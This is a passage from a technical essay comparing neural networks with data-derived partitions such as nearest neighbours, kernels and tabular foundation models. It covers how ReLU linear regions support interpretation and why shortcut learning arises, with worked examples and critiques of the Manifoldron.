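The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues allow ordinary steps, but this adds an error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. In their first experiment, with 10,000 steps of 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a close match. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes the error for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by following the new input's gradient along the whole of each step. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to several optimisers used in practice, including Adam, with an error proportional to the step size. Their result applies to the output averaged over random choices of training batch.

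Courtois et al. and Guo et al. assume smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Domingos assumes that the output is differentiable in the weights, but a ReLU network's output is not differentiable where a unit switches on or off. Strictly speaking, these three proofs therefore do not cover the networks that divide space into exact polytopes.

### Whether the kernel form rules out feature learning

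Domingos wrote that his theorem "casts doubt" on the view that deep learning discovers new representations, because the gradients come from a predefined function and training only selects among them.

This doesn't follow if "selecting" includes changing which inputs count as similar. The path kernel depends on the path the weights take during training, which the labels influence, so nobody can compute it without first training the network. Courtois and colleagues trained a small GELU network to separate two halves of a plane. When they used the tangent kernel at the end of training to find the examples most similar to a given point, most of them had the same label. The network had learned to deform the space in which it compares inputs. Guo and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Domingos's reading, also report that the kernel evolves towards grouping inputs by class, and that leading networks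 outperform kernels fixed at random initial weights by a wide margin.

The counting argument against linear estimators also doesn't apply to a changing kernel. Domingos notes that path kernels can treat distant inputs as similar. For example, the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart in input space but close together in gradient space.

He also argued that the kernel form explains why networks often fail far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues found some support for this. A network that learned to fill in the outlines of shapes was almost perfect on familiar shapes but failed on a much more complicated one. Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with the argument. They trained networks to output, at each position in a 128-bit string, whether the number of ones so far was odd. A wide enough network with an architecture designed for the task had an error of only about 10⁻⁷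 on strings with twenty ones after training on strings with ten. Small changes to the architecture prevented it from learning the rule. A network's behavior away from its data therefore depends on which kernel its architecture and training produce, and showing that a kernel form exists doesn't determine which kernel that is.

### Nearest neighbours in learned coordinates

The rewritings all start from a finished network. A more practical way to blur the distinction is to store the examples and train only the comparison. ModernNCA, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for tables of data. A neural network φ turns each row into a list of new coordinates. The model then predicts the probability of a class by letting every stored example vote with the weight

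exp(−|φ(v) − φ(xᵢ)|) / Σⱼ exp(−|φ(v) − φ(xⱼ)|),

so that nearby examples count most and the weights add up to 1. In training, the model predicts the label of each row from other rows, and gradient descent adjusts φ to make those predictions better. To save time, each step uses only a random sample of the rows as possible neighbours. The method updates neighbourhood components analysis, which dates from 2004 and learned only a linear φ.

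Such a model combines the two kinds of partition. Suppose φ is a ReLU network and the model copies the label of the stored example closest to the input after both are mapped through φ. Setting the squared distances to two examples equal cancels the squared terms in φ(x), as it does for ordinary Voronoi cells. Since φ is affine inside each activation region, the boundary between the two examples is flat there. The stored examples thus divide the polytopes cut by the trained weights into smaller polytopes.

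TabR, published by Gorishniy and colleagues in 2023, uses the neighbours inside a network instead of taking a vote among them at the end. It encodes the new row, finds the 96 closest stored rows in the learned coordinates, and weights them by closeness. Each neighbour contributes an encoding of its label plus a learned correction based on the difference between its position and the new row's. TabR adds the weighted sum of these contributions to the new row's own encoding, and a few more layers turn the result into a prediction. Since those layers also receive the new row's encoding directly, the output doesn't have to be an average of the neighbours' labels.

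### Learning a metric from gradients

Recursive Feature Machines, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024, learn a comparison without training a neural network. They measure the distance between two inputs u and v as

√((u − v)ᵀM(u − v)),

where the matrix M determines how much each direction counts. At first M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

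1. Fit a kernel machine f to the training labels, with a similarity that falls off exponentially with this distance.
2. Compute the gradient of f at every training input, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and average the results. This average gradient outer product becomes the new M.

Suppose the target depends only on x + y. If f matches the target, its gradient always points along (1, 1), so M is a multiple of the matrix whose four entries are all 1. The distance between two inputs is then proportional to the difference between their sums. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, are at distance zero, and every example with the same sum helps predict the others. This is how a network gained its advantage over wavelets on targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d). In practice the first fit is imperfect and its gradients are noisy, so the procedure works only if that fit captures some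 of the target's structure.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found a similar matrix in trained networks. In each layer, WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, correlated strongly with the average gradient outer product for that layer's inputs. This suggests that the method captures part of what networks do when they learn features, but a correlation doesn't establish that the method captures all of it.

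A single M applies the same stretching everywhere, although a feature may matter in one part of the data and be useless in another. The 2025 extension xRFM splits the data with a tree and fits a separate Recursive Feature Machine in each leaf. Splitting also reduces computation, since fitting a kernel machine involves comparing every pair of examples.

### How tabular foundation models predict

A tabular foundation model learns its weights from tables other than the one it is used on. During pretraining, a transformer trains on a very large number of prediction tasks, in each of which it reads some labelled rows and predicts the labels of others. Its weights then stay fixed. To use it on a new table, one supplies that table's labelled rows together with the rows to predict.

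In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model first processes each column across the rows, then compresses each row into a single vector. The training rows exchange information through attention, and each test row reads from the training rows. For classification, the final step gives every training row n a weight αₙ, which depends on the dot product between learned projections of its vector and the test row's. The predicted class probabilities are

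Σ αₙyₙ,

averaged over several sets of weights, where yₙ has a 1 for the row's class and 0 for the others. Prior Labs calls this "soft nearest-neighbor retrieval". It is a vote among stored examples, as in ModernNCA. The regression version doesn't use this step.

Other models don't directly average stored labels to make a prediction. The model in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention to pass information from training rows to test rows, but a small two-layer network then produces the prediction.

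An example shows how both the data and the learned parameters affect a prediction. The training points are A = (0, 0) and C = (0, 1), which are blue, and B = (1, 0), which is red. The task is to predict the colour of (0.6, 0.9). If ModernNCA has learned to use only x, with φ(x, y) = 5x, then φ puts the query at distance 2 from B and 3 from A and C. B gets 58% of the vote, so the prediction is red.

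| Model | What the stored rows decide | What the parameters decide | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | which point is closest, and its label | nothing trained; the user chooses the distance | blue, from C alone |
| ModernNCA | the labels and who can vote | φ, trained on this table | 58% red |
| TabPFN-3 | the labels, who can vote, and how the rows compare | about 53 million weights, fixed before the table arrived | a weighted vote of A, B and C |

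If B is removed after training, the nearest-neighbour prediction stays the same, but ModernNCA now predicts blue with certainty, although φ hasn't changed. In TabPFN-3, removing B also changes the vectors for A and C, because the model computes each training row's vector using the other training rows. Changing C's label also changes the other rows' vectors, since the model adds each training row's label to its representation before comparing rows. The weights in the final average therefore depend on the labels, so TabPFN-3 isn't a linear estimator.

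### Whether tabular foundation models work like nearest neighbours

In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that these models mainly learn to retrieve relevant rows and combine their labels. They trained 88 models, each on a single real table, and tested them on unrelated tables. A model trained only on a table of handwritten digits could predict Californian house prices well. The two tables seem to have little in common except that comparing rows is useful for both.

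They then gave each model labelled rows followed by the same rows without labels, so it only had to find each row's exact copy. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance of ranking a random member of a class above a random non-member. Scores on this task correlated strongly (0.89) with scores on new rows. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fully grown decision tree also reproduces the labels of its training rows without retrieving anything, and a badly trained model is likely to do poorly on both tasks for many reasons.

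The intervention by Shaheen and colleagues is more informative. Attention normally uses separate learned projections for the row being updated and the row it takes information from. They made the two projections identical, which, with their normalisation, makes the attention score fall with the squared distance between the projected rows. If the models relied on some other kind of comparison, this change should have made them perform worse. For three pretraining tables that had produced poor models, AUC rose by 0.109 on average, and for three that had produced good ones, it fell by 0.003. With more than 1,700 pretraining tables, the difference was 0.0001.

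So a symmetric, distance-like comparison is enough in each layer. But each layer changes the representations that the next one compares, so a stack of layers can compute things that no single nearest-neighbour vote could. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out other mechanisms, and that they studied only models that use attention between whole rows and were pretrained on real tables. TabPFN-3 and Kumo Tabular learned from artificial tables instead.

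Qu and colleagues give the usual explanation for models of that type, which is that a model pretrained on tables from a random generator learns to approximate the Bayesian prediction. This is the best prediction someone could make if they knew how the generator works and had seen the labelled rows. Shaheen and colleagues object that this account can't explain transfer from digits to house prices, because a generator that only produces digits doesn't cover house prices. They concede that it might apply to models with broader pretraining.

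The two accounts are compatible in at least one case. If the generator is a Gaussian process, the average Bayesian prediction is exactly that of a kernel machine with one coefficient per stored example. Evidence that a model approximates Bayesian prediction therefore does not count against the model working like a kernel method.

### If everything is a partition

Any classifier divides its input space into the sets of inputs that receive each label. Calling networks, forests and nearest neighbours "partitions" therefore doesn't distinguish them from other classifiers, and one could object that it explains nothing about them. The same objection applies to rewriting a network as a tree or with the kernel formula. A network with random weights has an equivalent tree, and the kernel formula holds for a network trained on meaningless labels, so neither equivalence can explain why some networks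 predict well.

The reply is that the description becomes informative once we specify what determines the cells and how freely their values can vary. Changing one weight in a network can alter thousands of cells at once, including cells without data, whereas adding an example to a nearest-neighbour classifier has only a local effect. These differences affect how much data a model needs and how it behaves in regions without data.

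The two kinds of model still differ in whether they must keep their examples. A trained network can discard them, even when it is rewritten as a tree. Its kernel form needs both the examples and a record of the weights throughout training, so it describes the network more than it replaces it. ModernNCA and tabular foundation models, unlike ordinary networks, need both stored examples and trained weights to make any prediction. If they perform as well as ordinary networks, that is evidence for keeping the data, but not for Wang and colleagues' proposal to avoid trained boundaries, because these models rely heavily on a trained comparison.

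## Whether the regions make a model easier to interpret

A ReLU network is in one respect unusually easy to explain, although Wang and colleagues' first complaint about trained boundaries was that people can't interpret them. For any input, the activation pattern gives the exact affine function that produces the output, and anyone can read that function's coefficients. Several explanation methods build on this, and they differ mainly in how they handle the number of regions.

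### Reading off the affine function

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proposes OpenBox, a method that runs every training example through a trained network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, OpenBox computes the region's affine function and the inequalities that bound the region. In a classifier, the function gives each class a score, and its coefficients measure how much each input feature raises or lowers that score. An input belongs to the region because it satisfies the inequalities. Because OpenBox skips regions without data, its computing time grows only linearly with the number of examples.

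Two nearby points can have the same output but opposite explanations, even when both explanations are exact. In the four-unit network from the beginning, with h₄ as its output, the formula at (0.49, 0.49) is x + y − 1/2, so x and y raise the output equally. At (0.51, 0.51), just across the line x + y = 1, the formula is 3/2 − x − y, so x and y lower it. The output is 0.48 at both points.

Chu and colleagues want explanations to be exact, matching the network's behaviour completely, and consistent, so that similar inputs get similar explanations. They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. The tasks were telling ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers in small clothing images, with 600 test images for each. OpenBox's predictions were identical to the network's, while LIME's differed, greatly so for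 coats and pullovers. To measure consistency, they compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. With OpenBox, the coefficients were identical for about half the images, because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. LIME was less consistent.

The exactness result was guaranteed because OpenBox only rewrites the network's own predictions. Inside a region, its coefficients are the gradient of the class score, which earlier methods already used as an explanation. The region adds a measure of how far the input can move before that explanation can change. If z is a unit's weighted sum at the input and g is its gradient there, the unit's boundary is |z|/|g| away. The input can move in any direction by up to the smallest of these distances over all the units before the explanation can change. For (0.49, 0.49), this distance is 0.02/√2, or about 0.014.

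Exact coefficients can also be hard to read. For boots and bags, they highlighted sensible parts of the image, such as the heel and ankle. For coats and pullovers, they looked cluttered, although the network was more accurate than a single linear classifier (86.8% against 83.9%). Chu and colleagues then trained a version whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its coefficients picked out the collar and breast of the coat, and its accuracy was 86.7%. Both versions had exact regions, so the constraints on the weights made the coefficients easier to read.

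### How many examples share a region

An explanation is more useful if it covers a hundred examples than if it covers one. Sudjianto and colleagues built a similar tool, which they call an unwrapper, and counted the regions that contained training data in five networks. The table combines their counts with those for the clothing images.

| Data | Features | Hidden units | Training examples | Regions with data | Examples per region |
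|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots and bags | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 78 | 103 |
| Coats and pullovers | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 23 | 348 |
| Home loans | 55 | 10 | about 6,600 | 62 | 106 |
| Noisy wave | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
| Two noisy rings | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 3.0 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
| Credit applications | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the network. Ten units allow at most 1,024 activation patterns, so 8,000 images have to share them. But in the credit network, more than nine in ten occupied regions must contain exactly one training row.

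The main difficulty for exact explanations is that the networks people most want to explain are far larger than these, and in them almost every input may have its own region. The explanation is still exact, but it covers only one input and its immediate surroundings. Sudjianto and colleagues restrict their local interpretations to regions with enough data. In the credit network, 98.2% of the regions contained only one row or only one class.

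A network with thousands of tiny regions can still have a simple explanation if the regions have nearly the same affine function. Sudjianto and colleagues checked this by applying one region's linear model to the whole training set. Of the ten largest regions in the credit network, six had models that ranked the rows in their own regions poorly but the full dataset well, and these models had similar coefficients. The network had apparently learned something close to a single linear model and split it into thousands of slightly different pieces.

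### Merging the regions

To recover such simple models, Sudjianto and colleagues group regions whose data lie close together and whose coefficients are similar. They merge any small group (fewer than 30 rows, for instance) into the nearest large one, then fit a new linear model to each group.

Over 100 repetitions, merging reduced the credit network to an average of 1.6 groups. Its AUC on test data rose from 0.800 to 0.805, so an ordinary logistic regression would have been enough. Merging left the Boston network with about four groups and raised its average squared error from 0.0074 to 0.0079. Performance fell more on the two artificial datasets, which have strongly curved patterns. The AUC for the rings fell from 0.917 to 0.872, and the squared error for the wave rose by about half.

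On the home loans, merging reduced the 62 regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, with 85% of the loans, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value were important. In a group where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important feature was whether they were already behind on payments. A bank can check results like these against its knowledge of lending, which it couldn't easily do with 62 separate models.

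After merging, the linear models describe a replacement for the network and no longer match the original exactly. The replacement still uses the original network to assign each loan to a group, so the reason for the assignment is as complicated as before. Sudjianto and colleagues also calculate p-values for the merged coefficients, but these are probably too small, because the network used the same labels to form the regions.

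*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026), a more recent method, also explains how each input is assigned to a linear model. It first trains a student network with a single wide layer to imitate a deep "teacher". It then clusters the student's activation patterns into groups called regimes and fits a linear model to each. Finally, it trains a separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, to predict an input's regime from its features, so the assignment has readable coefficients too.

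The table compares REALM with both networks and with a single linear model. The first two rows show root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the third shows AUC, where higher is better.

| Data | Regimes | Single linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| Californian house prices | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
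| Forest cover types | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The student almost matches the teacher, so nearly all the loss in performance comes from replacing the student's many regions with a few linear models. REALM closes about half to three-quarters of the gap between a single linear model and the student. Cheng and colleagues measure how well REALM predicts the labels, not how closely it agrees with the teacher, so these figures don't establish that its explanations are true of the deep network.

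The gate predicted the regimes almost perfectly on the bicycle and forest data (AUC 0.988 and 1.000) but less well on the housing data (0.738). A variant called REALM-EG uses the gate to assign the regimes and then refits the linear models. The resulting model consists entirely of two layers of linear rules, and its performance was at most 1.6% worse across six datasets.

It is less clear whether a person could follow all these rules. The house-price model contains 150 linear models with nine numbers each, or 1,350 numbers. Its regimes average 88 training rows, but Cheng and colleagues require at least 100, so they add artificial rows labelled by the teacher to the smaller regimes. In the forest model, one soil type has a coefficient of −7.77 in one regime and +7.76 in another for the same class, so a user needs to know which regime applies before drawing any conclusion about that soil.

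More regimes can also make the assignment less stable. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each input is assigned to the regime with the highest linear score. Their guarantee against random noise in the input requires the highest score to exceed the others by a margin proportional to √(2 log(K − 1)), where K is the number of regimes. With everything else fixed, going from 10 regimes to 150 increases the required margin by about half.

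### Regions as units of meaning

Even with a list of a large image network's occupied regions, one can tell little about what the network has learned. SplineCam can draw the decision boundary between a few chosen images, but its drawings don't show whether the regions mean anything.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed groups of neighbouring regions as the basic units for describing what a network represents. They looked at the hidden layers, where the neurons from a given layer onward divide that layer's activation space into regions.

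Interpreting individual neurons instead of regions is difficult because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In this approach, the direction of an activation vector determines what it represents, and its length determines how strongly.

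Black and colleagues see two problems with directions. First, a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap and interfere, and the network needs its nonlinearities to suppress the interference. Second, changing a vector's length can change its meaning. In the four-unit network, for example, the output is 0 at (0.2, 0.2), 0.3 at (0.4, 0.4) and 0 again at (0.8, 0.8), although all three points lie in the same direction. In InceptionV1, scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah.

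Neighbouring regions usually have similar affine functions, because their activation patterns differ in only one unit. The exception is a unit with unusually large weights, such as h₃ in the four-unit network, which reverses the slope when it switches on. Black and colleagues therefore measured the distance between two patterns as the number of units that differ, and clustered nearby patterns. They tested three predictions.

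**Clusters should have a single meaning.** Most clusters of raw activations did, in both InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small, including clusters for particular kinds of animal and for strings of DNA. Clustering only the on-off patterns also produced clusters with a single meaning, such as one containing "http" and "https" and another containing words for groups of patients in medical trials. But most of the directions that a standard method extracted from the same activations had a single meaning too.

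There should be more boundaries between classes than within them. One test measured the density of boundaries between two images as the number of units active for one image but not the other, divided by the distance between the images' activations. In the trained network, this density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew in later layers. An untrained network showed no such difference.

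The prediction that boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid held only partly. Shrinking an activation vector took it across a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. Enlarging it often changed the predicted class in places with few boundaries.

The clustering results are weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because similar activations tend to have similar meanings under almost any theory. A better test would be to take a direction with several meanings and check whether each meaning has its own group of regions along that direction, but the directions that Black and colleagues compared with their clusters mostly had only one meaning.

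### Whether the exact shapes matter

Critics of the polytope approach argue that the exact shape of a region is mostly noise. A ReLU network often approximates a smooth function with flat pieces, and many arrangements of the pieces work equally well. A straight segment of length h joining two points on a curve misses it by at most about ch²/8, where c is the curve's second derivative. Segments can therefore be about √(8ε/c) long before the error exceeds ε, so a curve that bends four times as sharply needs segments half as long. The density of the breaks between segments reflects curvature, but the position of any one break means little, because moving them all slightly gives an equally good approximation.

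The density results fit this criticism well. A classifier's output has to change between classes, so we would expect more region boundaries between classes even if no single region meant anything. On this reading, statistics about many regions are useful, but listing and interpreting individual regions is not. The critics add that ReLU is only one of many activation functions that work, so a theory of what networks learn shouldn't depend on it.

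Defenders reply that convex pieces may still be useful for analysing these functions, and that one can record how much the slope changes at each boundary as well as where the boundary lies. In the four-unit network, crossing the line y = 0 near (0.1, 0) changes the activation pattern but leaves the output at 0, while crossing x + y = 1 near (0.5, 0.5) reverses the slope. Unlike a simple count, weighting boundaries by the change in slope would separate the important ones from the accidental ones.

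Transformers normally rescale activation vectors to a standard length before each layer processes them, which removes much of the difference between a short vector and a long one in the same direction. This is a further reason to treat directions, rather than regions, as the units of meaning. The two views would be compatible if every boundary passed through the origin, because each region would then be a cone, and a vector's direction alone would determine its region.

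The most practical objection is that clusters may be an inefficient way to describe combinations of features. A photograph can show a red car at night in the rain. If each of 20 such features has its own direction, a sum of those directions can describe any combination. A clustering gives each input only one label, so it might need a separate cluster for each of more than a million combinations. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters can't yet break a representation down into independent features, and they are unsure whether the benefits of clustering outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest looking for directions among the activation patterns instead.

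Research on language models has since relied heavily on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers still use exact regions to explain individual predictions. Cheng and colleagues mention ReLU Region Reasoning, a method published in January 2026 that computes the affine function for each input without merging regions.

### Explanations by example

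In a nearest-neighbour classifier, every training example also has its own region. The classifier's explanations can still be useful because they consist of cases a person can examine, such as an earlier loan that resembles the new one and ended in default. They are also exact, because that case determined the prediction. In the earlier example with three coloured points, the full explanation for the prediction at (0.6, 0.9) is that the closest point, C, is blue.

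A triangulation used for regression provides both kinds of explanation. In the earlier triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and labels 10, 20 and 30, each prediction is a weighted average of the three labels. It is also the value of the affine function 10 + 2.5x + 5y, whose coefficients can be interpreted in the same way as those OpenBox extracts from a network.

However, these coefficients can be very unstable, because they depend on the labels of only three points. If the label 20 should have been 24, the coefficient of x changes from 2.5 to 3.5. In a triangle a tenth of the size, the same error changes the coefficient by 10. Collecting more data makes the triangles smaller, so with noisy labels the predictions may improve while the coefficients get worse. A network's coefficients depend on weights fitted to the whole dataset, so they should usually be less sensitive to a single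 label.

The examples also become less informative as the number of features grows. The credit data has 35 features, so a simplex has 36 corners, and their average weight is below 3%. A list of 36 loans with small weights is hardly easier to understand than a list of 35 coefficients.

Another problem with the Manifoldron as a classifier is that its barycentric weights don't affect the predicted class, because all the corners of a simplex belong to the same class. The weights only locate the input inside the simplex. The useful part of the explanation is which examples of that class surround the input.

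Feature bagging weakens even this. With 100 small models of five features each, an input could fall inside 100 simplices with six corners each, giving up to 600 examples. Two examples that are close on one model's features may be far apart on another's. Each model's vote has a clear explanation, but the combined vote has the problem that Wang and colleagues criticised in random forests.

In models that learn how to compare examples, a different part is hard to explain, namely the comparison itself. In the earlier ModernNCA example, we know each stored point's exact share of the vote, but B's share was the largest only because of the learned coordinates. If a deep network produces those coordinates, we have to explain the network to explain why two points count as similar.

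Examples can also help explain ordinary networks. Chu and colleagues describe earlier work that uses influence functions to trace a prediction to the training examples most responsible for it. A network's own regions can also supply examples if enough inputs fall in the same region. Cheng and colleagues displayed sample images from REALM's regimes and found handwritten digits grouped by writing style and photographs of dogs grouped largely by pose and framing. These groups are easier to understand than the coefficients, which for images apply to the outputs of learned filters.

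That judgement, like most of the evidence on readability here, rests on researchers' own inspection of the results. No published user study appears to compare explanations from trained partitions with explanations from data-derived ones. A fair comparison would give each person one kind of explanation and ask them to predict how the model responds to a changed input, or to spot its mistakes. Coefficients might help more with predicting responses, and examples with spotting mistakes, particularly those caused by a wrongly labelled case.

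## Whether data-derived partitions avoid shortcuts

Data-derived partitions don't protect against shortcuts that come from the data or from the way a model compares inputs. Training also pushes networks towards shortcuts. This is Wang and colleagues' remaining objection to trained boundaries, and they expected a model built by geometry to avoid the problem.

### Rules that work until the data change

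*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

To illustrate shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when location no longer matched the category, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training images, and so would counting white pixels, because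 the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such data don't specify which rule people have in mind. The same limitation applies to a triangulation or a nearest-neighbour rule.

In one real case, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, this was enough for reasonably good predictions.

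### Why networks rely on the simplest feature

One cause of shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as simpler if a boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible.

Shah and colleagues built a dataset with 50 features, each of which determines the label by itself. On the first feature, all positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and all negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. The trained networks' accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers randomised the first feature in the test data, but no prediction changed when they randomised the other 49 instead. The result was the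 same with 249 banded features. The networks could learn the bands, because they reached 100% accuracy after the researchers removed the first feature.

The same thing happened with images. Each image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit to tell the classes apart, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

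Simplicity bias can even reduce accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. In another experiment, a classifier using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the other features, now with seven bands each, could reach 100%. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs, didn't make them use the banded features.

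Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, using data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. The network relies on the simple feature even if the classes are much closer together on it. These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies used partly synthetic data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in real data. The paper defines this bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

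### Why a large margin can favour a shortcut

A network can rely on a shortcut even when an equally simple feature is always right, and simplicity doesn't explain why. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes this to a preference for large margins. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example, and gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the boundary with the largest margin. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur made a related argument in 2021.

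A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with labels 1 and −1, and a linear classifier has the following features:

- The stable feature always equals the label.
- The shortcut is 10 or −10. Its sign matches the label in 900 examples and is wrong in the other 100.
- Each example has its own noise feature, which is √1,000 (about 32) for that example and 0 for all others.

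The classifier must give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative one a score of at most −1. Among the classifiers that do this, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights has the largest margin. A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum is 1.

The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 because its values are larger. The 100 exceptions get the wrong score, so the classifier has to correct each one by 2 through that example's own noise feature. Each correction takes a weight of size 2/√1,000, whose square is 0.004. The squared weights sum to 0.1² + 100 × 0.004 = 0.41, so the shortcut with 100 memorised exceptions has a larger margin than the feature that is always right.

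The classifier with the largest margin combines features, with the shortcut contributing 0.58 to the score and the stable feature 0.27. If the two disagree on a new example, the classifier follows the shortcut and gets the label wrong. The model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* behaved similarly. It used the shortcut wherever the shortcut worked and overfitted the remaining examples.

This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that simplicity bias produces small margins, but the two accounts probably explain different choices. Simplicity bias explains why a network uses a feature that needs one cut instead of one that needs four, while the margin explains which of several one-cut features it uses.

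### The argument for the Manifoldron

Wang and colleagues expect the Manifoldron to avoid shortcuts because it doesn't minimise a loss, but the margin account undermines this argument. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, the final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stopped at a poor solution. Many solutions fitted the data almost perfectly, and training favoured the one with the largest margin. Margins depend on distances between examples, which a nearest-neighbour rule also uses. With one training example per class, the largest-margin boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two examples. This is also the boundary between their Voronoi cells, so the largest-margin classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule make the same mistakes, although only the first minimises a loss.

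Wang and colleagues' evidence is a two-dimensional figure with a red and a blue cluster. As the blue cluster moves, the Manifoldron's boundary keeps its shape better than the other models' boundaries do. We would expect this, because moving all the examples of a class moves its triangulation without changing its shape. But the figure shows models built from the moved data, whereas shortcuts cause problems when a model built from the old data receives an input in a new place.

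The two triangles from the section on the Manifoldron illustrate the difference. Class 1 has corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and class 2 has corners (9, 1), (11, 1) and (10, 2). The point (1, 1) belongs to class 1. If the same object appears 9 units further right and half a unit higher, at (10, 1.5), it is inside the class 2 triangle, so the Manifoldron assigns it to class 2.

### Shifted digits on ten pixels

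Wang and colleagues did not test their shifted-digits example, but a strip of ten pixels is enough to work out how a nearest-neighbour rule would behave.

The pattern 11011 stands for a zero and 01110 for a one. The training zero is on the left of its strip (1101100000) and the training one is on the right (0000001110). In the new inputs, the zero is on the right and the one is on the left. The squared distance between two strips is the number of pixels in which they differ.

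| New strip | Distance to training zero | Distance to training one | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on the right: 0000011011 | 8 | 3 | one |
| One on the left: 0111000000 | 3 | 6 | zero |

Both predictions are wrong. If two shapes don't overlap, every lit pixel in either one counts as a difference, even when the shapes are identical. A different shape in the same place shares some lit pixels, so it counts as closer. The distance measure therefore contains the shortcut before any training.

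The faster version of the Manifoldron has the same problem when an input falls outside its envelopes, because it then searches for the nearest corner. Using random subsets of pixels doesn't help on average, since both distances shrink in the same proportion. A Gaussian kernel machine with one example per class also makes both mistakes, whatever the kernel's width.

A better feature is the largest number of lit pixels in any three-pixel window on the strip. This number is 2 for a zero and 3 for a one, wherever the digit appears. A nearest-neighbour rule that compares only this number classifies both new strips correctly, and so does a network that applies a threshold to it. Convolutional networks compute features in a similar way, by applying the same weights at every position. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from learning the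 location shortcut in their stars and moons example. In both cases, the model avoids the shortcut because of how it represents the image.

Stored examples do offer one safeguard, because a nearest-neighbour model could decline to answer when an input is far from all of them. A new strip in a familiar position matches its training example exactly, while the swapped strips are at a squared distance of 3 from the nearest example. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found that their networks stayed confident even when all the complex features contradicted the simple one. The Manifoldron doesn't use this safeguard, because it assigns every input outside the envelopes to the class of the nearest one.

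### A row number in the glass data

Wang and colleagues' benchmark probably contains a shortcut. One of its 20 datasets describes 214 fragments of glass, and the task is to identify each fragment's type, such as a building window or a headlamp. Their nearest-neighbour rule, which picks the most common type among the three closest examples, classified every test fragment correctly. The Manifoldron and the neural network both scored 98.4%.

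Other researchers found this task much harder. In *An adaptive multiclass nearest neighbor classifier* (2018), the best nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 28.0% of the fragments when it predicted each one from all the others. *A Bayesian reassessment of nearest-neighbour classification* (2008) reports a 35% error rate with 17 neighbours. Both studies used nine features, while Wang and colleagues list ten.

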